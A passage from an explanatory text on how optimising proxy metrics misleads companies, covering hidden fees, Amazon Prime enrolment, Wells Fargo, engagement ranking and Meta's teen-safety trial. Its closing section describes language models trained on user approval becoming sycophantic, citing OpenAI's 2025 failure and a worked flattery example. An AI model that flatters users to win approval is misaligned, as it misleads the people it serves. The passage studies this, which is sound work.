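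It therefore makes sense to choose a few groups before the test and treat any others as leads to check in a second experiment. Microsoft's guide to metrics recommends segments with ideally fewer than 20 groups, enough users in each group, and a likely connection to how people experience the product. It suggests including vulnerable users, such as newcomers and people with cheap devices. Some of these users may be missing from the data, because a person on a slow connection can give up before the page records the visit.

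Companies may also lack information about race, sex or disability, or have legal reasons not to use it. Ignoring a trait doesn't prevent unfairness, as the health algorithm shows. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. Estimating a missing trait can help, but errors in the estimates tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If the shop guessed which visitors were using a second language and was right about three quarters of those it identified, the measured loss would typically shrink from 0.6 points to 0.35.

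Rules against discrimination can also make an unequal outcome harder to correct. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance their audience by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the adverts because its policy, which cited federal law, didn't allow employment adverts to exclude either sex. They suggest that platforms could offer to distribute an advert equally across groups, so that advertisers wouldn't have to target each group separately.

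The hardest objection is that reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose the assistant can pass customers to a human, and 10% of first-language customers and 30% of second-language customers are confused. If the shop passes on 20% of each group, it treats them equally by one measure, but a third of the confused second-language customers get no help, even if the shop identifies confusion perfectly. If it helps everyone who is confused, it has to pass on three times as large a share of second-language customers as of first-language customers. Better software can't remove this conflict, because the groups' needs differ. Obermeyer and colleagues based their measure on the programme's purpose, which was to help patients with complex health needs, so they compared the health of people with the same score. By the same reasoning, the shop should compare how often confused customers in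 each group get help.

Knowing about a group's loss can also help the shop raise its overall conversion rate. If it gave first-language visitors the new assistant and kept the old one for everyone else, overall conversion would be 4.32%, compared with 4.2% if it switched everyone. Treating groups differently can create legal problems, so the shop might do better to remove the idioms and test the assistant again.

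## Sales and sign-ups gained by misleading customers

The conversion rate is a reasonable proxy to begin with because people usually buy things they expect to make them better off. If a visitor knows what a jacket is like and what it costs, and is free to leave, buying it is good evidence that they would rather have the jacket than the money.

That evidence is only as reliable as the buyer's information. Suppose a jacket is worth $110 to a visitor. The product page shows a price of $100, but the checkout adds a compulsory $15 fee. The visitor would have left if they had seen $115 from the start. At the checkout, however, they may decide that it isn't worth starting again and pay the $115. The sale raises the conversion rate but leaves the customer $5 worse off.

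A subscription that renews automatically is even weaker evidence that a customer wants the service, because the seller treats silence as consent. A monthly payment shows that they want it only if they know about the payment and can easily stop it. Pressure to decide quickly also makes a sale less reliable evidence, since it leaves people little time to compare prices or read the terms. Designers and regulators use the term "dark patterns" for interface designs like these, which steer people into choices they would not make if well informed.

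### Hidden fees at StubHub

Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed a test by StubHub, a ticket resale website that charged buyers a fee of about 15%. Since January 2014, StubHub had included the fee in every price it showed. In August 2015, it kept this design for half of its US visitors and showed the other half the fee only at the checkout. Several million people took part over about ten days. The hidden-fee group contained 50.11% of them, which is a sample ratio mismatch in a test of that size. The researchers traced the mismatch to two faults and excluded the affected visitors.

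Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more because they chose more expensive seats. These seats account for at least 28% of the extra revenue.

The fee did put people off when it appeared. Among visitors who reached the last page, 18.5% of the hidden-fee group bought, compared with 33.4% of those who had seen the full price from the start. But visitors in the hidden-fee group had been 19% more likely to select a ticket, and enough of them went on to buy to more than make up for those who left. Fewer than a quarter went back from the checkout to look for something cheaper.

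The two groups differed only in when they saw StubHub's full price, so the timing must have caused the extra sales, even though everyone saw that price before paying. It's less clear how much the buyers lost. Rivals such as Ticketmaster also held back their fees until the checkout, so some people who left after seeing StubHub's full prices may have bought similar tickets elsewhere.

An earlier StubHub test, in 2012, assigned whole football matches to one design or the other. This avoided one kind of spillover, because the two groups were not competing for the same tickets. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for the 33 matches with upfront fees than for the other 66, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.076).

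A guardrail on customer retention would not have stopped the launch. Over the next 12 months, buyers from the hidden-fee group were 3.3% less likely to abandon StubHub. Blake and colleagues advise caution about this result because hiding the fee changed who bought, and because a purchase also teaches people that the site is reliable. Among people who had logged in before the test, the difference was only 0.65% and not statistically significant, but there was still no sign that hidden fees drove customers away.

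Customers also did not learn to expect the fee. StubHub began hiding it from everyone on September 1, and over the next three months, people who had already encountered the hidden fee spent as much per purchase as people who were new to it. Even visitors who had been to the site at least ten times before the test spent 15% more when the fee was hidden.

Hiding a charge doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues cite an experiment on more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that didn't show its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people began a purchase, but more gave up at the end, and sales didn't change.

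The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in August 2024 over its hidden fees and countdown timers, according to deceptive.design, a website that tracks dark patterns. A federal rule that took effect in May 2025 requires sellers of live-event tickets to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. Before then, a company that showed full prices would have lost sales to rivals that didn't. Because the rule applies to every seller, it removes one of the main reasons for hiding fees.

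### Whether customer anger is a dependable guardrail

StubHub's customers may have stayed because they didn't feel misled. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested both how people feel about dark patterns and whether they work. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans about privacy, then told them they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan that was free at first and then charged monthly. Participants could accept or decline the plan.

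In the neutral version, people chose "accept" or "decline". The mild version labelled acceptance as the recommended option and hid the option to decline behind "other options". To decline, people had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people couldn't skip for several seconds, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

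| Version | Share who accepted the plan | Increase over the neutral version | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | – | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points | None detected |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points | Strong |

More than half of the people who accepted under the mild version would probably have declined under the neutral one, yet the mild version left people no more annoyed than the neutral one did. A company that used annoyance as its guardrail would reject the aggressive design and launch the mild one. If it continued to test designs this way, it would tend to keep those that mislead people without their noticing.

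A rise in anger is therefore a good reason to stop a launch, but the lack of a rise is weak evidence that customers understood what they agreed to. The experiment has limits, since nobody paid for the plan and the researchers measured people's mood within minutes. Real customers might get angry later, if they notice the first bill.

Among people shown dark patterns, the plan's price had no detectable effect on how many accepted it, which is hard to explain if they were weighing its benefits against its price. Less educated participants were also significantly more susceptible to mild dark patterns, so a company that looked only at total sign-ups would also miss this unequal effect.

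In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked particularly well. Loaded language and claims about what other customers were doing had moderate effects. Messages telling people to act now didn't increase purchases, so pressure to decide quickly may be less effective than its popularity with sellers suggests.

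### Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and video. The case is unusually informative because the FTC had obtained Amazon's internal documents, including accounts of its experiments. The claims below, up to the court's ruling, are allegations from the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023).

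Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. During checkout, Amazon showed non-members a page they couldn't skip, with a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase, and the trial became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. To refuse, shoppers had to find a smaller blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom of the page.

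Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with 15 options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, and measured its success by how many cancellations it prevented. Some customers stopped partway through, believing they had already cancelled. Amazon used the process in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023.

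Amazon staff tried several times to make joining Prime clearer. In 2018 they showed a small share of customers a page with a button that read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" link and a more visible price. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime department ended the project. At a meeting in June 2019, a senior executive told the department to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon launched a clearer page across the United States, with a proper button for refusing. Subscriptions fell again, and by December executives had decided to reverse the change because Prime would miss its financial goals. The size of these falls is blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

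If a sign-up page misleads people, replacing it with an honest one should reduce sign-ups. Suppose 1,000 people a day join a service, 200 of them by accident. A new page that prevents every accident and puts off nobody else will show a 20% loss in an A/B test. The test is accurate, but its baseline includes the accidental sign-ups. One of the Amazon memos in the complaint made this point. It called the company's approach "short sighted" because the company compared clearer designs with the existing page and looked mainly at sign-ups and paid members, and it suggested considering customers' trust as well.

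Amazon judged its shopping design group partly by a different metric, the number of customer "frustrations" it eliminated, and this group pushed for the clearer pages. The arrangement resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of giving hard-to-measure tasks to someone else. But the group had no authority to change the Prime pages, so the disagreement went to an executive over both departments, who ruled out any change that would reduce enrolment. A separate team can protect a quality that the sales target omits only if it can overrule the team with that target.

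If the FTC's account is right, Amazon's executives knew that the Prime subscriber count included people who had not meant to sign up. They had surveys in which customers gave "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime" as their reason for cancelling, and an internal estimate of how many subscribers were unaware of their subscription. They chose to pursue the count anyway, which makes this closer to a deliberate trade-off at customers' expense than to a failure of measurement.

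Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that on September 17, 2025, the judge rejected Amazon's request to decide the case in its favour without a trial. The judge also found that Amazon had broken the law on online subscriptions by collecting customers' billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether the pages had tricked people into joining and whether cancelling was too hard.

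Amazon and the FTC settled before the jury reached a verdict. They did so on September 25, the second day of a trial that the lawyers had expected to last 30 days, according to Alston & Bird (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds work out at about $43 each, or roughly three months of Prime. The whole settlement was about a tenth of Prime's yearly income from subscription fees, which the complaint puts at $25 billion.

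The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, a prominent statement of the price and renewal terms, and a cancellation option as easy to reach as the sign-up option. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2025). The company said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). It also told reporters that the required designs largely matched those it already used (California Insider).

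The settlement binds only Amazon. The FTC had written a general "click-to-cancel" rule for subscriptions, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making it.

### Wells Fargo's invented accounts

The headline metric at the American bank Wells Fargo was the number of products each household held, and managers set branch staff aggressive targets for opening accounts. Some employees met the targets by opening accounts that nobody had asked for. Many of the bank's results therefore involved no action by the customer, whereas every sale or sign-up counted at StubHub and Amazon began with a customer's click.

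When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo in September 2016, it said employees might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts without permission. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for improper sales practices. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Unlike Amazon, it admitted wrongdoing, including collecting fees it wasn't entitled to and misusing customers' personal information.

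This is a clear case of adversarial failure, since the people whom the bank judged by the metric could also enter the numbers themselves. The bank could have caught it with an audit that phoned a random sample of new account holders and asked whether they had wanted the account, because many would have known nothing about it. An audit of Amazon's sign-up records would not have revealed the problem there, because the customers had really clicked to sign up but did not understand what the click did.

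Complaints were also an unreliable warning sign at Wells Fargo, because most customers had no fees to complain about. Only about 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts incurred fees, totalling about $2 million.

### Telling convenience from deception

Sellers can fairly reply that making it easier to buy often helps customers. Someone who wants a jacket but gives up on a badly designed form is worse off, and so is someone who has to retype their address for every order. Even someone who signs up by accident may be glad they did. The FTC alleges that when designers asked Neil Lindsay, the executive then in charge of Prime, about dark patterns, he replied that once people became members, they would see what a great programme it was and stay.

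A design can raise the conversion rate by making a purchase more convenient or by misleading customers. A saved address will help to sell a jacket just as well when the full price is in large type, but a hidden fee helps only while customers don't notice it. To check a design that has won its A/B test, a company can state the price and terms plainly and test it again. If most of the gain disappears, it probably depended on customers not knowing something.

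Amazon's 2020 page changed the price display, the sign-up button's label and the way to refuse all at once, so some of the sign-ups it lost may have been from people who understood Prime but found it easier to say no. The company could have distinguished these people from accidental members by changing one element at a time and asking new members whether they knew they had joined, what it cost and when the first payment was due. It would have needed to survey a random sample of them, because a survey of people who cancel misses everyone who hasn't noticed the charge.

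Refunds are another check, if they are easy to get. Suppose the shop writes to every buyer a week later, states plainly what the product does and doesn't do, and offers a free return. With the old assistant, 5% of the 6,400 buyers accept, leaving 6,080 sales. With the new one, 10% of the 6,720 buyers accept, leaving 6,048 sales, so its entire gain is gone. The shop should compare remaining sales per visitor, not just refund rates among buyers, because it assigned visitors to the assistants at random, but the two assistants may have attracted different kinds of buyer.

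For subscriptions, a company can check whether customers use the service. The FTC's complaint refers to Prime members who began to cancel, didn't finish, and used no Prime service in the following 30 days. If Iliad had reminded them of benefits they valued, they should have gone on to use some of those benefits. Use is imperfect evidence, since people can value a service they rarely need, but a large group of paying customers who use nothing needs an explanation.

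The most direct check is to ask buyers some months later whether they would make the same choice knowing what they know now. Regret is much more common than formal complaints, so the shop doesn't need many answers. If 5% of the old assistant's buyers regret their purchase and 10% of the new one's do, about 430 replies per version would give the shop its usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas detecting a doubling of serious complaints would take 235,000 visitors per version. The shop should send reminders and check who hasn't replied, because buyers who feel cheated may be more likely to answer, or may have stopped opening its emails.

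## Clicks, viewing time and return visits on online platforms

Most online platforms are free to use and earn money from adverts, so they judge changes by clicks, viewing time and return visits. These are weaker evidence than purchases that people got what they wanted, because a purchase costs money, which gives people a reason to think first. Someone may click because a headline misled them, or keep searching because they haven't found the answer.

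### A search engine that earned more by getting worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant compared with the search results. Bing's long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue, so a team that approved any change that raised these two metrics would have approved the bug.

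The researchers avoided this trap by splitting the number of searches, or queries, into parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of user activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. People who come back for more sessions probably found the search engine useful, but people who need more queries to finish a task are probably struggling.

Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. Worse results might raise queries per session to 2.25 and reduce sessions to 9.8. Total queries would rise by about 10%, to 22, even though people were working harder and returning less often. Bing therefore preferred changes that increased sessions per user and reduced the queries needed for each task.

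Queries per task is hard to measure because software has to estimate where one task ends and the next begins. Queries per session is easier to count but rises when someone has more things to look up. A fall in either number can mean people gave up, so a company has to check whether they found what they were looking for.

Sessions per user also has a statistical drawback. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer barely narrowed the uncertainty about the percentage change in this metric. A longer test brings in more users, but their session counts also vary more, because frequent users build up dozens of sessions while newcomers have one. Changes in the metric Bing trusted most were therefore among the hardest to detect. Other companies rely on similar proxies, and OpenAI, for example, has treated return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

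### YouTube's move from views to satisfaction

YouTube has replaced its main proxy twice. It originally recommended videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles and preview images. The first replacement came in 2012, when it began to favour videos that people went on to watch. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company. The change would have failed an A/B test judged by views, but YouTube kept it because it had decided that views were the wrong measure.

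Watch time has its own bias, towards longer videos, which Goodrow illustrated in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). In his example, someone asks how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches them in a minute, and another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes and may or may not leave them able to tie it. Goodrow's colleagues from Google's search engine wanted to rank the short video first, but Goodrow preferred the long one. A watch-time target rewards the extra nine minutes, whereas a search engine designed to save people effort would count them against the video. Each ranking is reasonable for some visitors, since people come to YouTube for entertainment as well as instruction, but watch time counts the minutes equally whether a viewer is enjoying the jokes or waiting for the knot.

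YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued" watch time. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos, and tests it on responses left out of training.

Each replacement removed a known way to score well without serving viewers. A misleading preview can get people to click but rarely to watch for ten minutes, and a video that people finish and then regret should get a poor rating. But the ranking system now relies on predicted opinions, which can introduce errors that clicks and watch time would not have. Viewers can also love a video that misinforms them. YouTube deals with that separately by having trained people rate how reliable videos are and using their ratings to decide what not to recommend.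 All of this is YouTube's own account, and the company hasn't published the experiments outsiders would need to judge how much better off viewers are.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook also tried to improve on a crude metric. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would promote "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) by favouring posts that led people to respond to one another over posts they scrolled past. It said this would be better for people's well-being. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

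The new ranking gave points for each kind of response it expected a post to receive.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 200 likes would score 200. A post that started a quarrel, with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 long comments, would score 220 from 35 responses. The points measured how much people responded, so an insult could add as many points as a kind reply.

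Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had made their posts more negative to keep their audience. One Polish party said its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. If these accounts are accurate, the metric changed what parties posted as well as what Facebook showed its users, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

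Staff proposed several remedies, including no longer boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. The company did this for some political and health content. But according to an internal message from 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was reluctant to go further and would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. The company had replaced time spent with MSI as a better sign of well-being, but was now giving the metric priority over evidence of harm.

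Facebook also reduced the value of an angry reaction in stages, from five likes to zero in September 2020. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, report that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their overall activity didn't change. Facebook appears not to have reached the Pareto frontier before this change, because it could still reduce these harms without reducing activity.

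These findings come mostly from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked in 2021. The documents are a selection, and the parties' descriptions of their own behaviour are not experimental evidence. Facebook replied that divisions in society long predate it. That may be true, but the internal criticism concerned only which posts the points system promoted.

### An outside audit of Twitter's ranking

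Researchers outside a platform can rarely test its ranking, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did so in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected about ten tweets from the top of each person's usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and about ten from a feed of the newest tweets by accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a random order. Because each person judged tweets from both feeds, differences between users couldn't explain the results.

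Among political tweets, 62% of those chosen by the ranking algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Readers also said the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents.

The study then asked people which tweets they wanted to see. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but on average they rated the political tweets it chose below those in the chronological feed. Predicted engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, where people often respond to things they would rather not have seen.

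Milli and colleagues also estimated the effect of ranking the same tweets by people's stated preferences. Compared with Twitter's engagement-based ranking, this would have shown people less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from the other side, because people tended to want tweets they agreed with.

The audit covered only a few weeks on one platform, and its chronological baseline wasn't neutral because a chronological feed favours people who post often. It also measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from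 untrustworthy sources. Their political polarisation didn't measurably change.

A more targeted change did have an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Over ten days, this shifted how warmly people felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. That is small for one person but could matter across a whole platform. Together, these studies suggest that which posts a feed promotes matters more than whether an algorithm chooses them.

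### Ranking by something other than engagement

A company can use other signals alongside engagement. A typical feed scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted user responses, so engineers can add a predicted survey answer or a measure of quality as another term.

The practitioners whose views Cunningham and colleagues collected think engagement ranking became standard for a good reason, as there is strong evidence that it keeps more people on a platform than a chronological feed does. They also report that adding other signals can keep even more people. These signals include surveys about individual posts, indicators of quality such as whether a publisher is original, and "diverse engagement", which means approval from people who usually disagree. A post that both political camps like is more likely to be useful than one that only one camp likes, which may be flattering that camp.

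When quality and retention rise together, the gain tends to take time to appear, as it did with Facebook's quality rules and YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos. *Notifications* (Meta's analytics team, 2022) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent one group only the few notifications they were most likely to value. These people visited less at first, but over about a year the loss turned into a gain. An ordinary A/B test would have ended too early to show that the policy was better.

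These cases are encouraging for patient companies, but they aren't a random sample. Platforms are more willing to publish results that make both their product and their profits look good. These cases are also easier than most, because a well-run company will eventually adopt a change that keeps people coming back. The problem is harder when people would be better off using the product less, because optimising for long-term retention then works against their interests.

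A platform could leave that choice to its users by giving them controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that often few people use such controls, although those who do give useful information about quality. Low usage became a central issue in a 2026 trial of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

### Instagram's "Take a Break" on trial

In 2023, 29 US states sued Meta, alleging that it had broken a law on children's data. Four of the states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, also accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young users and of misleading the public about the risks. The first trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, the jury's verdict would have been only advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would have decided whether Meta was liable.

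Much of the early testimony concerned Take a Break, an Instagram feature from 2021 that suggests a pause after a set period of use. Teenagers originally had to turn it on themselves. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and early 2023, testified that the team had asked to turn it on by default. The team expected leaders to reject this for all teenagers, so it narrowed the request to those joining at 13, but leaders still rejected it, according to MLex (2026).

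Volichenko told the jury that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." These metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Volichenko described a fear of large declines, which several levels of managers would have had to report and explain to their superiors.

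### How many teenagers used it

The usage figures from Meta and from news reports are compatible because they measure different things, although the figures in the news reports differ by a factor of ten and Meta's earlier figure seems to contradict them all.

| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| More than 90% | Teenagers in early tests who kept the reminder on after setting it |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who had turned the feature on at one point, before it was the default |
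| 0.165%, later 0.2% | Teenagers who turned it on and then took the suggested break |

*Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) defines the smallest figure. Out of 1,000 teenagers, about 18 turned the feature on, at least 16 would have kept it on if the early tests were typical, and about 2 took a break. This reconstruction is rough because the counts may come from different months. Outlets also disagree about whom the 1.8% covers. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* gives it as a share of Instagram users, not only teenagers, and notes that Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, doubted its accuracy.

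Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, published the 90% figure in a blog post in December 2021, a day before he testified to Congress about young people and social media. The figure was accurate for the few people who had chosen the feature, but it would have misled most parents. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few people had chosen it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

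### Mosseri's account

Mosseri said Take a Break had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and regretted that Instagram hadn't fixed it sooner, but denied that the company had stalled. "Most teens didn't want it," The Jerusalem Post quotes Mosseri as saying, but Instagram still made it the default for teenagers in September 2024. In Mosseri's view, that made the early figures moot. The states' lawyer replied that Instagram made the change after the states had sued.

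Mosseri also argued that the lawyers were dwelling on one feature among many, and that low percentages are normal. Only about one person in 50 posts a photo or video to Instagram on a given day. *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyers added that even a tiny share of its teenage users amounted to hundreds of thousands of people. An optional feature can be useful to a minority, but for a tool against excessive use, the relevant figure is the share of teenagers using Instagram excessively who use the tool, and none of the figures gives that.

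The claim that teenagers didn't want the feature is weaker. Most people leave default settings alone, so low take-up of an optional feature is weak evidence of what they want. Fogu conceded that Meta knew fewer people would use its safety tools if they were off by default, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, a study of documents from lawsuits against platforms, report that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break feature. Likewise, if nearly everyone had left a default reminder on, that wouldn't have proved they wanted it.

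### What the testimony says about incentives and harm

A break reminder works by reducing use, so it will look like a failure in any test that measures success by use. The feature can stay off even if nobody wants teenagers to come to harm, simply because managers have to explain a fall in viewing time but not lost sleep. The leaked message about MSI shows the same priorities at Facebook two years earlier.

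TikTok made a similar priority an explicit rule. Chapman and Steinberg report that its leaders initially required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5%, and called this limit a "guardrail". Guardrails normally limit the harm to users from pursuing a headline metric, but this one limited how much a safety feature could reduce that metric. A tool that cut screen time by 10% would have failed the requirement, even though cutting screen time was its purpose.

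The evidence about Meta's motives is limited. Volichenko was there for less than a year and was describing decisions made higher up. Volichenko also testified that a manager had said the well-being team existed partly to protect Meta from lawsuits, but that account of the company's purpose is second-hand. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, gave broader support, describing a culture in which staff obsessed over user numbers and pushed safety aside, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Both were critics of the company by then. The documents and Fogu's concession make it plausible that the expected loss of engagement counted heavily against the default, but the evidence supports no firmer conclusion.

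None of this shows that leaving the reminder off harmed anyone. Volichenko's team predicted that making the reminder a default would lower use, but a fall in use doesn't show whether teenagers valued the lost minutes. Meta denied designing its products to addict children, and said its own research had found no clear link between adolescents' use of social media and poor well-being.

The states' expert on harm, the psychologist Jean Twenge, testified that the evidence as a whole showed a "clear causal path" from heavy use to poor mental health. Under cross-examination, MLex reports, Twenge accepted that this conclusion was about social media in general, not Facebook or Instagram, and that none of Twenge's academic papers stated it so definitively. One of Twenge's own charts showed that boys who never used social media were unhappier than boys who used it for up to five hours a day. This fits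 poorly with the claim that risk rises steadily with use, though it doesn't rule out harm, since boys who avoid social media may differ in other ways.

In another case earlier in 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, $6 million. According to The Jerusalem Post, a New Mexico judge required Meta to provide $567 million for work on teenagers' mental health. These decisions settle legal responsibility in particular cases but don't measure what effect a break reminder would have had.

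Meta could have measured that by turning the reminder on for a random half of new 13-year-old users, comparing the two groups' late-night use, and asking both groups some weeks later how they slept and whether they regretted the time they spent. Effects on general well-being might have been too small to detect, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, but late-night use is easy to count and Instagram has many users.

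### The settlement

Meta settled on August 26, 2026, in the second week of the trial and before Zuckerberg had testified. It admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Some accounts, such as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), give a total of about $18 billion because they count a separate agreement with Texas. The states had said they could seek nearly $200 billion.

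The remaining $5 billion or so depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar restrictions and making comparable payments. If they do, Meta must also tighten its own limits. Bansal and Hendrix name the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Ticket sellers had the same problem with hidden fees.

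Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, most of which must stay in place for 10 years:

- a daily limit of two hours across Facebook and Instagram, which teenagers can remove only with a parent's permission
- no access to feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. by default
- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes in a day
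- muted notifications during school hours and hidden like counts by default
- the option of a feed that Meta's algorithms don't personalise

Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Meta must also get better at identifying users' ages. The agreement does not restrict infinite scroll, which some critics consider a central part of the problem. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, describes an opposing concern that the states obtained concessions that would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them.

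The judge approved the deal on the day Meta announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, so it is in force. It ended these states' claims without a ruling on whether Meta broke the law. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. In November 2026, the American Enterprise Institute still described the full payment as only potential.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't otherwise binding. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the reports will apparently be confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the figures.

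The auditor's choice of metric will matter a great deal. Béjar has called for "effectiveness obligations", which would judge Meta by results rather than by the features it has launched. Because the prompts are on by default, adoption will be close to 100% even if every teenager dismisses them, and Volichenko described the original reminder as easy to dismiss. Hours of use after midnight, including use through accounts that give a false age, would be a much better test.

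## Language models optimised for approval, sales and persuasion

Training a language model on a metric optimises for it much more strongly than choosing between finished versions in an A/B test, because training finds behaviour that scores well, including behaviour nobody thought of. AI companies train their models partly on users' approval, and this contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025. Researchers have also used sales and persuasion as metrics in experiments.

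### How a reward signal changes a model

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage. Developers give the model prompts, rate its replies using reward signals, and adjust it so that highly rated replies become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The weight developers give each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

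Suppose the shop trains its assistant on thumbs-up ratings. When shoppers ask for its opinion of something they have picked out, the assistant flatters them in 20% of its replies and is honest in the rest. Shoppers give a thumbs-up to 75% of the flattering replies and 70% of the honest ones. With the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, training in an idealised case changes the odds of a flattering reply as follows:

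new odds = old odds × e^(*d*/*β*)

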